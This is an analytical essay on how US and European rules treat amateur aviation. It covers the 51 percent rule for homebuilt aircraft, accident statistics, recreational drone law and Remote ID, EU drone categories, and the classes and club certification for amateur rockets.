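Builders can't charge for rides, but they can sell the plane. Section 21.191(g) concerns why they took on the project, so a builder who started it as a hobby and later sells the plane because they need the money still meets it. The airworthiness certificate transfers with the aircraft. In 1947 homebuilders themselves proposed a stricter rule that would have made a buyer get the plane certified again as though the buyer had built it, but today's rules don't require this.

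Someone who builds planes in order to sell them fails the purpose test. That intent is hard to prove, since a builder who sells after a year of flying may have changed plans or may have intended to sell from the start. Builders can also sell unfinished projects. If the buyer is also an amateur, the earlier builder's work counts toward the majority of the work that amateurs must do, but only if the records survive. EAA advises against buying a project without a builder's log.

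Sales are common enough to matter for safety. *NTSB* (Wood, 2012), a news report on accident investigators' findings for 2011, lists 102 crashed homebuilts that their owners had built and 125 that their owners had bought used. The own-work test gives no information about the second group of owners. Buyers can't get the certificate that lets an original builder do the plane's required yearly inspection, so they must pay a mechanic for it. Many also receive no proper flight manual, because the builder never wrote one.

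### Kits and hired help

The 51 percent rule was easy to apply when builders started with wood and tubing. Kits began to appear around 1968. The FAA accepted most of them but rejected one for the Pitts, an aerobatic biplane, because the wing ribs and welded fuselage arrived finished. In 1982 it began publishing a list of kits that leave enough work for the builder. Its 1983 guidance ruled out kits made up entirely of finished, predrilled parts.

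Kits became more complete over time. Van's Aircraft, a leading kit maker, has sold both standard kits and "quick-build" versions that it says cut building time by 35 to 40 percent, and the FAA has accepted both. Spangler (2008) noted in *Homebuilt Aircraft* that a kit could match or beat the performance of a factory plane at about a third of the price. Some kits had turbine engines and pressurized cabins. Such planes attracted buyers who wanted the aircraft more than the hobby, and companies formed to help them build it.

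In July 2006 the FAA set up a rulemaking committee to advise it on this. The members included FAA officials, kit makers, EAA and a company that sold building help. In their February 2008 report, they agreed that many amateurs were using too much paid help, and that in the worst cases somebody else had built most of the plane and the owner had signed a false statement. The form didn't require owners to say who else had worked on the aircraft, so the FAA often couldn't tell when this had happened. The committee wanted the agency to deny certificates in such cases and refer the most blatant ones to the Justice Department.

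The members couldn't agree on how to count tasks. The form had columns for the kit maker and the amateur, and many evaluators marked both when both had worked on a task. The builder needed only one more mark than the manufacturer to qualify. In a hypothetical case, the builder does 31 of 100 tasks alone, the manufacturer does 29 alone, and on the other 40 the manufacturer does nearly everything and the builder adds a finishing touch. If both get credit for shared tasks, the builder has 71 marks to the manufacturer's 69 and qualifies. If each task counts only for whoever did most of it, the builder has 31 to the manufacturer's 69 and doesn't qualify.

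The FAA wanted one mark per task, but most of the industry members wanted to keep shared credit, mainly because they feared the economic effects of losing it. In an article that Spangler quotes, Dick VanGrunsven, the founder of Van's Aircraft and a co-chair of the committee, argued that shared credit lets a manufacturer contribute tooling and a builder contribute skilled labor. That fairly describes riveting predrilled sheet metal, but it doesn't fit the committee report's example of a composite fuselage, where the builder might only sand the rough edges and still share the credit.

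Some members proposed a separate category for "custom" aircraft, with industry safety standards and no majority requirement. The FAA's representatives discouraged new rules unless someone could make a clear safety case for them. That was reasonable, but the existing majority test doesn't have much of a safety case either. A kit plane assembled by professionals is probably no more dangerous than the same plane assembled by a beginner. The test makes more sense as a barrier to the shift that Kaplow describes, because without it a manufacturer could avoid certification by shipping its planes as kits and having a partner assemble them.

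### The 20 percent proposal

In July 2008 the FAA published its own proposal, which would have required an amateur to fabricate at least 20 percent of the aircraft and assemble at least 20 percent as part of the overall majority. The fabrication minimum was the more important of the two, because a builder who starts with nearly finished parts can complete many assembly tasks without making much. It would have set a numerical threshold for the old principle that completing a kit must involve more than assembly.

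That November the FAA revived the committee to help it respond to public comments, with a note that it "will not reconsider" the proposal. This could mean that the agency had made up its mind or had dropped the idea. Either way, the guidance it issued in September 2009 doesn't include the minimum. It requires the builder to do more than half of fabrication and assembly combined, with no separate floor for either. It still excludes kits made entirely of finished parts.

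The FAA changed the paperwork more than the test. Builders must now state how much paid help they used and who provided it. A national FAA team evaluates kits, replacing local offices that had used different methods, and inspectors may visit a building-assistance shop while work is under way. Kits the FAA had evaluated before the change could keep their old status unless the manufacturer made major changes or the builder hired help. The changes make cheating riskier, but the FAA still relies heavily on the builder's own records.

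### The accident record

The best study of homebuilt safety is the NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It compared homebuilts with similar aircraft from 2001 to 2010, using only personal and business flights for the comparison group. The NTSB also investigated all 224 homebuilt accidents of 2011 in depth, analyzed an EAA survey of owners and builders, and interviewed people in the field. These are the rates for 2010:

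| Rate in 2010 | Homebuilt | Comparable aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 21.17 | 9.49 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 5.27 | 1.56 |
| Accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 9.07 | 5.54 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 2.26 | 0.91 |

Over the whole decade, the fatal accident rate per flight hour was about four times as high for homebuilts as for the comparison group. The rates are estimates because the hours come from an FAA survey. The true gap may have been larger, because the NTSB's choice of comparison group probably overstated the danger of the other aircraft.

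Many homebuilt accidents happen on early flights. Among accident aircraft with known flying time, 9 percent of homebuilts had flown for fewer than ten hours, compared with 0.3 percent of other aircraft. In 2011, 10 of the 102 owner-built homebuilts that crashed did so on their first flight, and 14 of the 125 bought used crashed on the new owner's first flight.

Structural failures were uncommon, so amateurs seem to build airframes that hold together. Engine trouble and loss of control in the air were the usual problems, and loss of control accounted for 44 percent of fatal homebuilt accidents. The pilots had at least as much total experience as other private pilots, but those who crashed had less time in the type of plane they were flying. A checklist of who did which building task wouldn't reveal either problem.

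The NTSB made 12 recommendations to the FAA, none of which involved changing the 51 percent rule. They included a documented test of the fuel system before certification and an official check that the flight testing was complete. The NTSB also suggested allowing a second qualified pilot on some test flights, which the FAA began to do in 2014.

Fatal accidents in homebuilts have fallen since. KITPLANES's *EAB Accident Rate Drops to Historic Lows* gives 51 in fiscal 2014 and 40 in fiscal 2015. EAA's *Good News for Experimental Accident Totals* (2024) gives a preliminary 29 for fiscal 2024. EAA (2026) gives the latest figure, also 29, for the year to September 2025. The total number of accidents, fatal and nonfatal, has been less steady. FLYING's *McSpadden Report Shows Decline in General Aviation Accidents for 2023* reports that accidents in fixed-wing homebuilts rose in 2023 from 145 in 2022.

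EAA credits its education programs. That seems plausible, but their effect is hard to separate from that of better equipment and a general improvement in flying safety. The figures also don't account for hours flown, and EAA has an interest in how they look. A rough calculation suggests that homebuilts are still much more dangerous than average. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for all general aviation in fiscal 2024. To match that rate with 29 fatal accidents, homebuilts would have had to fly about 4.3 million hours, nearly five times what they flew in 2010.

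None of these rates separates harm to people on the ground from harm to those aboard, so they don't show how much of the extra risk falls on each group.

### A kit without the 51 percent rule

Since 2004 the FAA has had a middle category, light-sport aircraft, for small and simple planes. Manufacturers declare that these planes meet standards agreed within the industry, and the planes don't need a type certificate. In July 2025 a rule known as MOSAIC (Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification) opened the category to much heavier aircraft by replacing a weight limit, 1,320 pounds for most light-sport planes, with a limit on stalling speed.

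MOSAIC did not change the wording of the 51 percent rule, but it gave some kit buyers another option. Under a new paragraph of section 21.191, an owner can get an experimental certificate for a plane assembled from a light-sport kit. The manufacturer must already have certified an aircraft of that type, and its assembly instructions must meet an FAA-accepted industry standard. The paragraph does not require the owner to do a minimum share of the work, or anyone to build for education or recreation. An earlier version for smaller light-sport kits closed in October 2025.

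This comes close to the "custom" category that some committee members wanted in 2008. A buyer who can't or doesn't want to do half of the work can choose a kit whose design meets a recognized standard, while someone with an original design still has to build most of it. That seems better than asking inspectors to work out who did which part of the work, although it helps only those who want a plane that some manufacturer already offers.

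### Ultralights

The smallest aircraft need no airworthiness certificate or registration, and their pilots need no license. Part 103 of the aviation regulations, which dates from 1982, covers these ultralights, which have one seat and are flown only for sport or recreation. A powered ultralight must weigh less than 254 pounds empty, not counting floats and safety equipment such as a parachute. It may carry at most five gallons of fuel and can't exceed 55 knots, about 63 miles an hour, at full power in level flight. Pilots must stay away from congested areas and open-air crowds, give way to other aircraft and fly by day.

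Part 103 limits the size of the aircraft and the purpose of the flight, regardless of who built the machine. Companies can therefore sell finished ultralights, which now include electric aircraft that take off vertically. Pivotal, a California company, began taking orders in January 2024 for the Helix, a one-seat aircraft with eight electric rotors and a starting price of $190,000. The fuel limit hardly affects a battery-powered machine, though the weight limit restricts how much battery it can carry. Pivotal trains its customers before they fly, but Part 103 doesn't require training.

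## Hobby drones: flying strictly for recreation

In the United States, people who fly small drones for fun need less permission than people who fly the same drones for work. The exemption began with model airplanes, which took skill to build and fly. Congress rewrote it after shops started selling drones that almost anyone could fly. In 2011 hobbyists had no binding federal rules of their own, but they now have to pass a test, register, and in most cases fit their drones with a radio beacon.

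### Model airplanes and a one-page circular

For decades the FAA left model aircraft almost entirely alone. Its one-page *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981) asked modelers to choose sites away from homes, schools and hospitals, stay below 400 feet, and give way to full-size aircraft. It also asked them to keep spectators away until a new model had flown successfully, and to tell an airport if they flew within three miles of it. All of this was voluntary. The FAA explained that modelers were generally concerned about safety and used good judgment.

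That was reasonable to believe in 1981. A radio-controlled plane could take weeks to build, and a beginner flying one without help would probably crash it. Many people learned at clubs belonging to the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), which had its own safety code and insured its members. The difficulty of the hobby therefore served some of the same purpose as the exam in amateur radio. Modelers also had to watch the plane to control it, which kept it close.

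By the early 2010s, a buyer could have a four-rotor drone hovering within minutes of opening the box, because satellite positioning and motion sensors kept it steady. The drone could carry a camera and send back live video from far away. The buyer could fly it without ever meeting another modeler, and could sell the pictures it took.

At first, the FAA separated flyers by purpose. In a 2007 notice, it made its rules mandatory for commercial unmanned flights and kept the voluntary approach for hobbyists.

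### Raphael Pirker's flight

Raphael Pirker, a Swiss pilot, was the first person the FAA fined for flying a drone recklessly. According to the FAA's complaint, in October 2011 Pirker flew a Ritewing Zephyr, a small flying wing with a camera, around the University of Virginia at heights from 10 to 1,500 feet. He flew it through a tunnel with cars in it, under a crane, and within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and one person on a sidewalk had to dodge it. The FAA also alleged that someone was paying Pirker for pictures of the campus and medical center. It imposed a $10,000 penalty in 2013.

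Pirker argued that the Zephyr was a model aircraft, so the ban on careless or reckless operation of an "aircraft" didn't cover it. An administrative law judge agreed in March 2014, reasoning that the FAA's reading would also cover a paper airplane or a toy glider. The NTSB, which hears appeals in such cases, reversed the ruling that November, holding in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) that an aircraft is any device used for flight, with or without a person aboard. It sent the case back for a hearing on whether the flying had been reckless, but Pirker and the FAA settled before that was decided. AINonline's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015) reports that Pirker paid $1,100 and admitted nothing.

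The board's definition also mattered to hobbyists because it didn't depend on the alleged payment. If a toy plane was an aircraft, hobbyists had been able to fly freely mainly because the FAA chose not to apply most of its rules to them.

Commercial operators had less freedom than hobbyists. *Aerial Photography Company Settles With FAA Over Illegally Flying Drones* (Vanian, 2017) reports that SkyPan, which took aerial pictures for companies such as Wells Fargo, agreed to pay $200,000 over unauthorized flights in New York and Chicago from 2012 to 2014. The FAA had proposed a penalty of about $2 million.

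### A ban on rules, and the fight over registration

In 2012, Congress turned the FAA's restraint toward hobbyists into a legal duty. Section 336 of that year's aviation law said the agency "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met five conditions. The flight had to be strictly for hobby or recreation. The flyer had to follow community-based safety guidelines within the programming of a nationwide organization, which in practice mostly meant the AMA. The aircraft could normally weigh no more than 55 pounds and had to give way to manned aircraft, and anyone flying within five miles of an airport had to notify it first. The FAA could still punish flyers who endangered other air traffic.

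This suited people who already belonged to a club but was a poor fit for someone who had just received a drone for Christmas. National Law Review's *Model Aircraft Registration Rule Shot Down* describes the FAA's concern that hundreds of thousands of consumer drones would take to the air over the 2015 holidays. That December the agency required owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register, which meant paying $5, giving their names and addresses, and marking each drone with a number. Those who didn't could face fines and up to three years in prison.

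John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist near Washington, sued and argued the case without a lawyer. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down the registration rule as it applied to model aircraft. The FAA had argued that the law had always required aircraft owners to register, and that it was merely starting to enforce this against modelers. The court found that the rule put new duties and penalties on people who had never before had to deal with the agency. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," wrote Judge Brett Kavanaugh. He acknowledged that registration might well improve safety and noted that Congress could change the law.

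Congress did so within seven months, restoring the registration rule in a defense bill that December. It left the rest of section 336 in place for the time being.

Taylor had also challenged Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rules for small drones, in a separate case filed in August 2016. The D.C. Circuit rejected that challenge in July 2018, holding in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* that a hobbyist who failed any one of the five conditions came under Part 107. The same is true under current law, so a hobbyist who breaks a condition can also break the commercial rules, usually by not having a pilot's certificate.

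### Eight conditions

In October 2018 Congress repealed section 336 and replaced it with section 44809 of the aviation code. The U.S. Code's *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft* lets people fly a small drone without FAA certification if they meet eight conditions:

1. They fly strictly for recreation.
2. They follow the safety guidelines of a community-based organization, which it must develop in coordination with the FAA.
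3. They, or an observer beside them, keep the drone in sight.
4. They give way to manned aircraft and don't interfere with them.
5. They get permission before flying in controlled airspace, which is mostly around airports.
6. They stay within 400 feet of the ground in uncontrolled airspace, with some exceptions.
7. They have passed a knowledge and safety test and can prove it.
8. They have registered and marked the drone.

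Hobbyists once only had to give notice before flying near airports, but now they need permission. The bigger change is that the FAA can again make rules for them on registration, identification, operating limits and other safety and security matters. The exemption still lets them fly without a pilot's certificate.

The FAA couldn't apply all of this at once. Its *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft* (2019) acknowledged that it had not yet recognized any organization or written the test. Under a strict reading of the law, hobbyists would have had to stay on the ground or get a commercial certificate. The agency let them fly under existing club guidelines or its own basic ones, and postponed the test. Congress had allowed 180 days to develop the test, but it didn't appear until June 2021. The FAA began recognizing organizations in 2022.

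These are the main differences now between flying for fun and flying for any other reason under Part 107:

| | Recreation | Part 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Free, online, and nobody fails | 60 questions at a test center, 70 percent to pass, about $175 |
| Registration | One number for all of a person's drones, and none for drones under 250 grams | A separate number for each drone, whatever its weight |
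| Height | 400 feet above the ground, or higher at approved sites | 400 feet above the ground, or above a structure the drone stays close to |
| Safety rules | An organization's guidelines, plus the conditions above | The FAA's own regulations |

The recreational test has 23 questions. Anyone who gets one wrong reads an explanation and tries again until the answer is right. A certificate therefore shows only that someone has clicked through the basic rules, which is much less than even the easiest amateur radio exam shows. Still, the test probably reaches many people who would otherwise not know that rules exist.

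### Clubs that write rules

The second condition gives private organizations unusual authority. To be recognized by the FAA, an organization must be a tax-exempt membership group devoted to model aviation, support local clubs and flying sites, and have safety guidelines covering all aspects of the hobby. The FAA reviews the guidelines and can withdraw recognition if an organization later changes them without coordinating with the agency.

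The FAA's current guidance, *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft* (2025), explains that flyers don't have to join an organization but should be able to tell an inspector or police officer whose guidelines they are following. They may only do what those guidelines cover, so they can't, for instance, fly at night under guidelines that don't deal with night flying. The FAA's guidance isn't binding, but the conditions it explains are.

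This arrangement makes sense for jet-powered models or organized racing, where experienced hobbyists know more than most officials. An organization can also revise a rule about a new kind of model faster than an agency can. The arrangement makes less sense for someone flying a new drone in the park, who must follow rules written by a group they may never have heard of. Congress kept a condition that worked when beginners needed a club, although new drone pilots don't need one.

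The 2024 amendments mostly helped clubs. They let hobbyists fly above 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace from FAA-approved sites, with the agency's prior authorization. They also directed the agency to prioritize club requests for areas where drones may fly without remote identification. AMA's *2024 FAA Reauthorization Bill Passed* (2024) called the law imperfect but welcomed the changes, which the AMA had been seeking since 2018.

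The FAA's June 2025 circular turned these amendments into procedures. Only a recognized organization can apply for a fixed site, either for itself or for a school, and the agency wants requests for new event sites at least 90 days ahead. Drones of 55 pounds or more must use such sites. The AMA told clubs in *FAA Releases Updated Advisory Circular AC 91-57D* (2025) that the rest of the guidance was largely unchanged. Flyers without a club gained little, since the circular confirms that launching from a roof doesn't raise the 400-foot limit by the height of the building.

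### A license plate that broadcasts

Nobody on the ground can read the registration number on a drone 300 feet up. In January 2021 the FAA published a rule on remote identification. During a flight the drone broadcasts its identifier, position, height and speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, along with the location of the person controlling it. Someone nearby can pick this up with a suitable phone app. The broadcast doesn't include the owner's name, but the FAA can match the identifier to its registration records and share the result with police.

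Owners of older or homemade drones can attach a small broadcast module, which transmits the takeoff point instead of the controller's current position. They can also fly without broadcasting inside an FAA-recognized identification area, typically a club field. The FAA first proposed requiring drones to also send this information over the internet, but dropped the idea after strong objections from hobbyists and others.

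The Remote ID requirement took effect for flyers in September 2023, but the FAA delayed full enforcement until March 2024. For hobbyists, it covers only drones that must be registered, so those under 250 grams are exempt. Manufacturers responded to the weight limit, and the Chinese company DJI sells popular camera drones that weigh 249 grams.

Tyler Brennan, who owns the drone-racing store RaceDayQuads, challenged the rule in court. Racers often build their own drones and fly them through goggles that show live video, using the kind of transmitter the FCC fined HobbyKing over. Brennan argued that making pilots broadcast their location amounted to a warrantless search. In July 2022 the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*, reasoning that people who fly drones in the open air generally can't expect the drone's location, or their own while flying it, to be private. The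 court left open a later challenge if police used the data to build up a lasting record of someone's movements.

The decision seems right for a drone over a public park, but less so for a hobbyist flying alone in a back garden, whose position any stranger with the app can see. Amateur radio operators also have to identify themselves, but a call sign doesn't reveal the operator's exact location.

### The same flight, for a different reason

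The FAA applies the purpose test to each flight separately. Its 2025 circular says that a recreational flight can't be for any compensation, "monetary or otherwise," or serve a business, and that one flight can't mix recreation and commerce. A real estate agent can film a street for pleasure on Saturday as a hobbyist, but needs a Part 107 certificate to film it for a listing on Monday, even with the same drone at the same height. If the drone weighs 249 grams, it must also have its own registration and broadcast its identity for the Monday flight, but not for the Saturday one.

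The FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014) gave examples of which flights counted as recreation. *Public Comment Period to Close Soon on FAA's Interpretation of Model Aircraft*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, lists taking photographs for personal use as a hobby, but not a realtor's taking photographs for a listing. AOPA, an association of private pilots, adds that checking whether a commercial crop needed water didn't count as recreation, while checking vegetables grown for personal enjoyment did. The FAA withdrew the interpretation in 2019 because Congress had repealed the law it interpreted, but the present test draws the same distinction.

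It is harder to classify a flight as recreational when the flyer later finds a new use for the footage. In a May 2015 legal memo, the FAA looked to the flyer's intention. A hobbyist who happened to film a newsworthy event could sell the video later, but a person who took off mainly to get footage for sale was flying commercially. Frequent sales could be evidence of the flyer's original intention. Motherboard's *The FAA Tells the Media It Can't Use Drones for Journalism* pointed out that somebody could also gather news and give it to the media for free. So two people could film the same flood in the same way, and only one would be breaking the law because of why they took off.

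The memo interprets section 336, which has been repealed, but Rupprecht Law's *FAA Interpretation on News Gathering Using a Model Aircraft* suggests that the memo is still some guide to how the FAA might read the current wording. If so, a later sale doesn't make an honest hobby flight illegal. But the sale may be the only evidence of the flyer's intent, and someone who sells often will have trouble showing that the flights were recreational.

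Online video raised the same problem. JD Supra's *Drone on Drones* describes a hypothetical hobbyist who posts a video on a site without advertising that later begins to run ads. The FAA then told its inspectors that posting a video online didn't automatically make the flight commercial. It also told them they had no authority to suggest that people take videos down, according to Alan Armstrong Law's *FAA Director of Flight Standards Service Issues Notice Relating to Enforcement/Education*. This was sensible, since the alternative was to regulate flights according to a website's business model.

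A flight is not recreational just because the pilot is unpaid. The FAA's *Recreational Flyers & Community-Based Organizations* gives the examples of photographing a high school football game for the school's website and surveying a coastline as a volunteer for a charity. Both fall under Part 107, and the agency advises anyone in doubt to assume that Part 107 applies.

The law is more lenient with schools. In the FAA legal memo *Educational Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, Govan and Griffith (2016) tried to clarify when student flights counted as a hobby. Congress later declared that university drone flights for education or research are recreational, and in 2024 it added elementary and secondary schools. The definition includes federally sponsored research. A university team with a federal grant can therefore survey a beach under the recreational rules, but a retiree doing the same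 survey for a charity can't.

Carlton Fields' *FAA Treats Commercial Newsgatherers and Citizen Journalists Differently* described the distinction between hobby and commercial use as perhaps untenable. The distinction is a weak measure of danger. The best argument for it is probably that paid pilots fly more often and have a client waiting, which gives them a reason to fly in bad weather or too close to people. But Part 107 also covers a volunteer flying at a football game, who has little of that pressure.

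Whether a flight is strictly recreational has also mattered less since 2016. Before Part 107, a company generally needed individual approval for its flights. Now anyone aged 16 or over can get a certificate by paying a fee and passing an exam, so a careful hobbyist whose flight isn't strictly recreational can comply after a few weekends of study.

### How many hobbyists

In October 2024 the FAA counted about 388,000 recreational registrations and 397,000 commercial ones, but a recreational registration can cover any number of drones, while each commercial drone needs its own. The counts also omit hobbyists' drones under 250 grams and drones whose owners never registered. Hobbyists probably have far more drones than commercial operators do, though no count confirms this, and there are clearly enough hobbyists to matter.

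### The collision over Los Angeles

On January 9, 2025, the Palisades fire was burning on the western side of Los Angeles, and the FAA had closed the airspace around it to drones. Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top level of a parking structure in nearby Santa Monica and flew it toward the fire to see the damage. It flew more than a mile and a half, and Akemann lost sight of it.

The drone struck a Super Scooper, a plane that skims water from the sea and drops it on fires. Quebec had lent the plane to Los Angeles. The two crew members landed safely, but the collision left a hole about three by six inches in the left wing, and the plane was out of service for several days while houses were burning. Repairs cost at least $65,000.

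Akemann agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanor, unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. He also agreed to pay for the repairs and do 150 hours of community service in support of wildfire relief. His lawyers said that he had relied on the manufacturer's geofencing, software meant to keep a drone out of restricted areas, and that it had failed.

According to prosecutors, the flight broke two of the conditions in section 44809, line of sight and airspace restrictions, so it would have been illegal for a hobbyist or a professional. Registration and remote identification can help investigators find a pilot afterward, but they don't stop a drone from flying into a plane. In 1981 an owner would have lost control of a model aircraft long before it got a mile and a half away. Drones have removed that natural limit, and the rules now depend on flyers choosing to keep their drones close.

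Geofencing would be a more direct replacement, since it acts before the harm occurs. But it depends on manufacturers, and American rules don't require it. DJI announced that month that its app would warn American users about most restricted areas instead of blocking takeoff.

### Europe drops the hobby test

The European Union instead sorts drone flights into three categories according to risk, and doesn't separate hobby flights from commercial ones. Under Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, a wedding photographer and a teenager flying the same drone in the same place follow the same rules.

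Most hobby flights, and many paid ones, fall into the "open" category, which needs no advance authorization. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within the pilot's sight, and normally remain within 120 meters of the ground. It can't drop things, carry dangerous goods or fly over crowds. Riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight, go into the "specific" category and usually need either an authorization based on a risk assessment or a declaration that the operator will follow a standard procedure. The "certified" category covers flights comparable to manned aviation, such as carrying passengers.

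Within the open category, the rules depend on the drone's weight and its distance from people who aren't taking part:

| Subcategory | Typical drone | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Under 250 grams, or under 900 grams with the right safety class | The lightest may pass over individuals; pilots of heavier ones must avoid doing so |
| A2 | Under 4 kilograms, with the right safety class | Normally 30 meters, or 5 in low-speed mode |
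| A3 | Under 25 kilograms | No bystanders in the area, and 150 meters from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas |

Manufacturers put a class label on each drone, starting at C0 for the lightest, to show which technical requirements it meets. Pilots of drones weighing 250 grams or more generally have to pass a 40-question online exam, and flying close to people in A2 requires a further exam. Operators must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more. They must also register if a lighter drone carries a camera or another sensor that can record personal data, unless the drone is a toy. The sensor rule addresses a privacy risk that doesn't depend on weight and that American registration rules don't cover.

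The European rules depend on facts that a police officer can check by looking at the drone and the people around it. They also avoid the problem of later sales, since a photographer doesn't need to know in advance who will want the pictures. But the rules are more detailed, so a beginner has to learn the classes and distances. A hobbyist in an empty field also has to follow the same rules as someone flying there for a client.

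European drone rules still make some allowances specifically for amateurs. People who build a drone for their own use don't need a class label, but if it weighs 250 grams or more, they must fly it under the A3 rules, well away from other people. A drone assembled from a single ready-to-assemble kit doesn't count as privately built, which avoids the long argument American regulators had over homebuilt planes. National aviation authorities can also authorize model aircraft clubs to let members fly under the club's own procedures, including above 120 meters. The authority can set conditions and withdraw the authorization if the club doesn't enforce them.

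## Amateur rockets: a limit on size, with no test of purpose

The United States defines an amateur rocket as any unmanned rocket below certain limits on power and altitude. Despite the name, the American rules, like European drone rules, don't depend on the user's purpose. A student, a retired engineer and a company with paying customers can all launch an amateur rocket on the same terms.

### Total impulse

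Hobbyists and regulators both measure a rocket motor by its total impulse, which is its average thrust in newtons multiplied by its burn time in seconds. NASA's *model rocket engine designation* explains the label on a typical small motor, the C6-4. The 6 means an average thrust of 6 newtons, and the C means a total impulse of at most 10 newton-seconds, so the motor burns for less than two seconds. The maximum doubles with each letter, from 2.5 newton-seconds for an A motor to 40,960 for an O.

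Total impulse is a sensible measure of size because it is the momentum the motor can give the rocket. Ignoring gravity, air resistance and the weight of the fuel burned, 1,000 newton-seconds would accelerate a 10-kilogram rocket to 100 meters per second and a 20-kilogram rocket to 50. The lighter rocket would climb much higher, so a limit on total impulse doesn't by itself determine how high a rocket can go.

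The FAA's *Amateur Rocket and Commercial Space Operations*, part of its instructions to air traffic staff, gives the legal definition of an amateur rocket as an unmanned rocket whose motors deliver at most 889,600 newton-seconds (200,000 pound-seconds) in total and which "cannot reach an altitude greater than 150 kilometers," or 93.2 miles. That much impulse would take almost 89,000 C motors. The impulse limit covers all of a rocket's motors together, so using many small ones doesn't avoid it.

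The definition doesn't mention pay, recreation or who built the rocket. It goes back to 1988, when the Department of Transportation wrote its first licensing rules for commercial launches and exempted small rockets. Congress had shown no sign of wanting to license them, and people then flew them mainly for fun or education. But as the FAA's *Requirements for Amateur Rocket Activities* (2007) points out, the exemption had no "provisions concerning financial interests," even though it used the word amateur. (American laws on frontier AI also use a size threshold, mostly based on the computing used in training.)

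### Three classes

The FAA divides amateur rockets into three classes, and the larger the rocket, the more the flyer has to tell the agency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Moored Balloons, Kites, Amateur Rockets, and Unmanned Free Balloons* sets these requirements:

| Class | Limits | Notice to air traffic control | Details to send with a request for special permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model rocket | At most 125 grams of slow-burning propellant and 1,500 grams in total; paper, wood or breakable plastic, with no substantial metal parts | None | Not normally needed |
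| 2, high-power rocket | Up to 40,960 newton-seconds | One to three days ahead: who, where, when, for how long and how high | 45 days ahead: number of rockets, fuels, launcher, recovery system, expected altitude, location, safety procedures |
| 3, advanced high-power rocket | Anything larger, up to the amateur limits | Same as Class 2 | Same as Class 2, plus range, stability, all major systems, likely impact areas, and countdown and mishap procedures |

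Class 2 and 3 flyers need special permission to launch at night, in controlled airspace or within five nautical miles of an airport. Most airspace above a few thousand feet is controlled, so high flights nearly always need this permission. Air traffic staff send every Class 3 request to the FAA's commercial space office for a safety analysis.

No amateur rocket may go into orbit or create a hazard, and none may enter another country's territory without an agreement between the governments. Class 2 and 3 rockets must also stay out of clouds, and an adult must be present at their launch to take charge of safety and give final approval.

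The main protection for bystanders is distance. Class 2 and 3 rockets must stay at least 1,500 feet or a quarter of their expected maximum altitude, whichever is greater, from any person or property not associated with the launch. A flight to 20,000 feet therefore needs 5,000 feet of separation. The rule doesn't cover spectators who are clearly part of the event. For licensed launches, the FAA counts spectators as members of the public, but it decided that rocket clubs were already protecting their spectators well.

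### What the clubs add

The federal rules include no test for flyers, but two national clubs, the National Association of Rocketry and the Tripoli Rocketry Association, test and certify them at three levels. Members need a certificate to buy high-power motors as well as to fly them, so the system is harder to avoid than the amateur radio exam, which a buyer of a cheap handheld radio can ignore.

Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Level 1 Certification Procedure* requires candidates to build, launch and safely recover a rocket with an H or I motor (up to 640 newton-seconds). Tripoli's *Level 2 Certification* adds a written test and a flight with a J, K or L motor (up to 5,120 newton-seconds).

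Level 3 covers everything larger and is much more demanding. Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Level 3 Certification Procedure* requires two experienced members to approve the design before construction starts. The candidate has to build the rocket, from a kit or from scratch, and document the work with photographs, including at least one that shows them building it. The rocket must carry two separate electronic systems for releasing the parachute, each with its own battery and wiring. One of the experienced members watches the flight and inspects the rocket afterward. The candidate fails if the motor blows up, the parachute tangles, the rocket drifts off the launch range, or it lands too damaged to fly safely again.

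High-power rocketry certification tests competence better than counting who did which task on a homebuilt plane, since the candidate has to show that the finished rocket works. The National Association of Rocketry's *High Power Rocketry Certifications* acknowledges that the program is "not foolproof," because one good flight doesn't guarantee the next.

Tripoli also checks the riskiest flights before the FAA does. Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Class 3 Flight Review Committee* describes how volunteers review every Class 3 flight planned for a Tripoli launch, and any other flight expected to go above 100,000 feet. Flyers must apply 90 days ahead. The volunteers estimate where the rocket could come down and reject projects whose recovery systems look unreliable. Flyers who don't report the result get no more reviews for three years. No agency asked for the 100,000-foot review, which Tripoli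 calls "internal self-regulation." But club rules apply only to club launches, and anyone willing to fly without Tripoli's insurance can take a Class 3 project straight to the FAA.

### Setting the limits with the hobbyists

The present classes come from a rule the FAA proposed in 2007 and adopted in December 2008. Until then, the exemption also required the motor to burn for less than 15 seconds and the rocket's ballistic coefficient to be below 12 pounds per square inch. The FAA calculated this coefficient by dividing a rocket's weight by its frontal area, so a heavy, slender rocket had a high one. Engineers normally include the shape of the nose as well, which the FAA admitted its version ignored.

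Together the two limits made it practically impossible for an amateur rocket to reach 150 kilometers, but only indirectly and with side effects. Many liquid-fuel engines work best when they burn for longer than 15 seconds. According to the FAA's *Requirements for Amateur Rocket Activities* (2008), someone with such an engine could either apply for a license, with analyses costing up to $100,000, or change the burn rate and accept a weaker or less safe rocket. The FAA replaced both limits with a cap on altitude. This was a clear improvement because it directly addressed the worry that amateur rockets might hit something in orbit.

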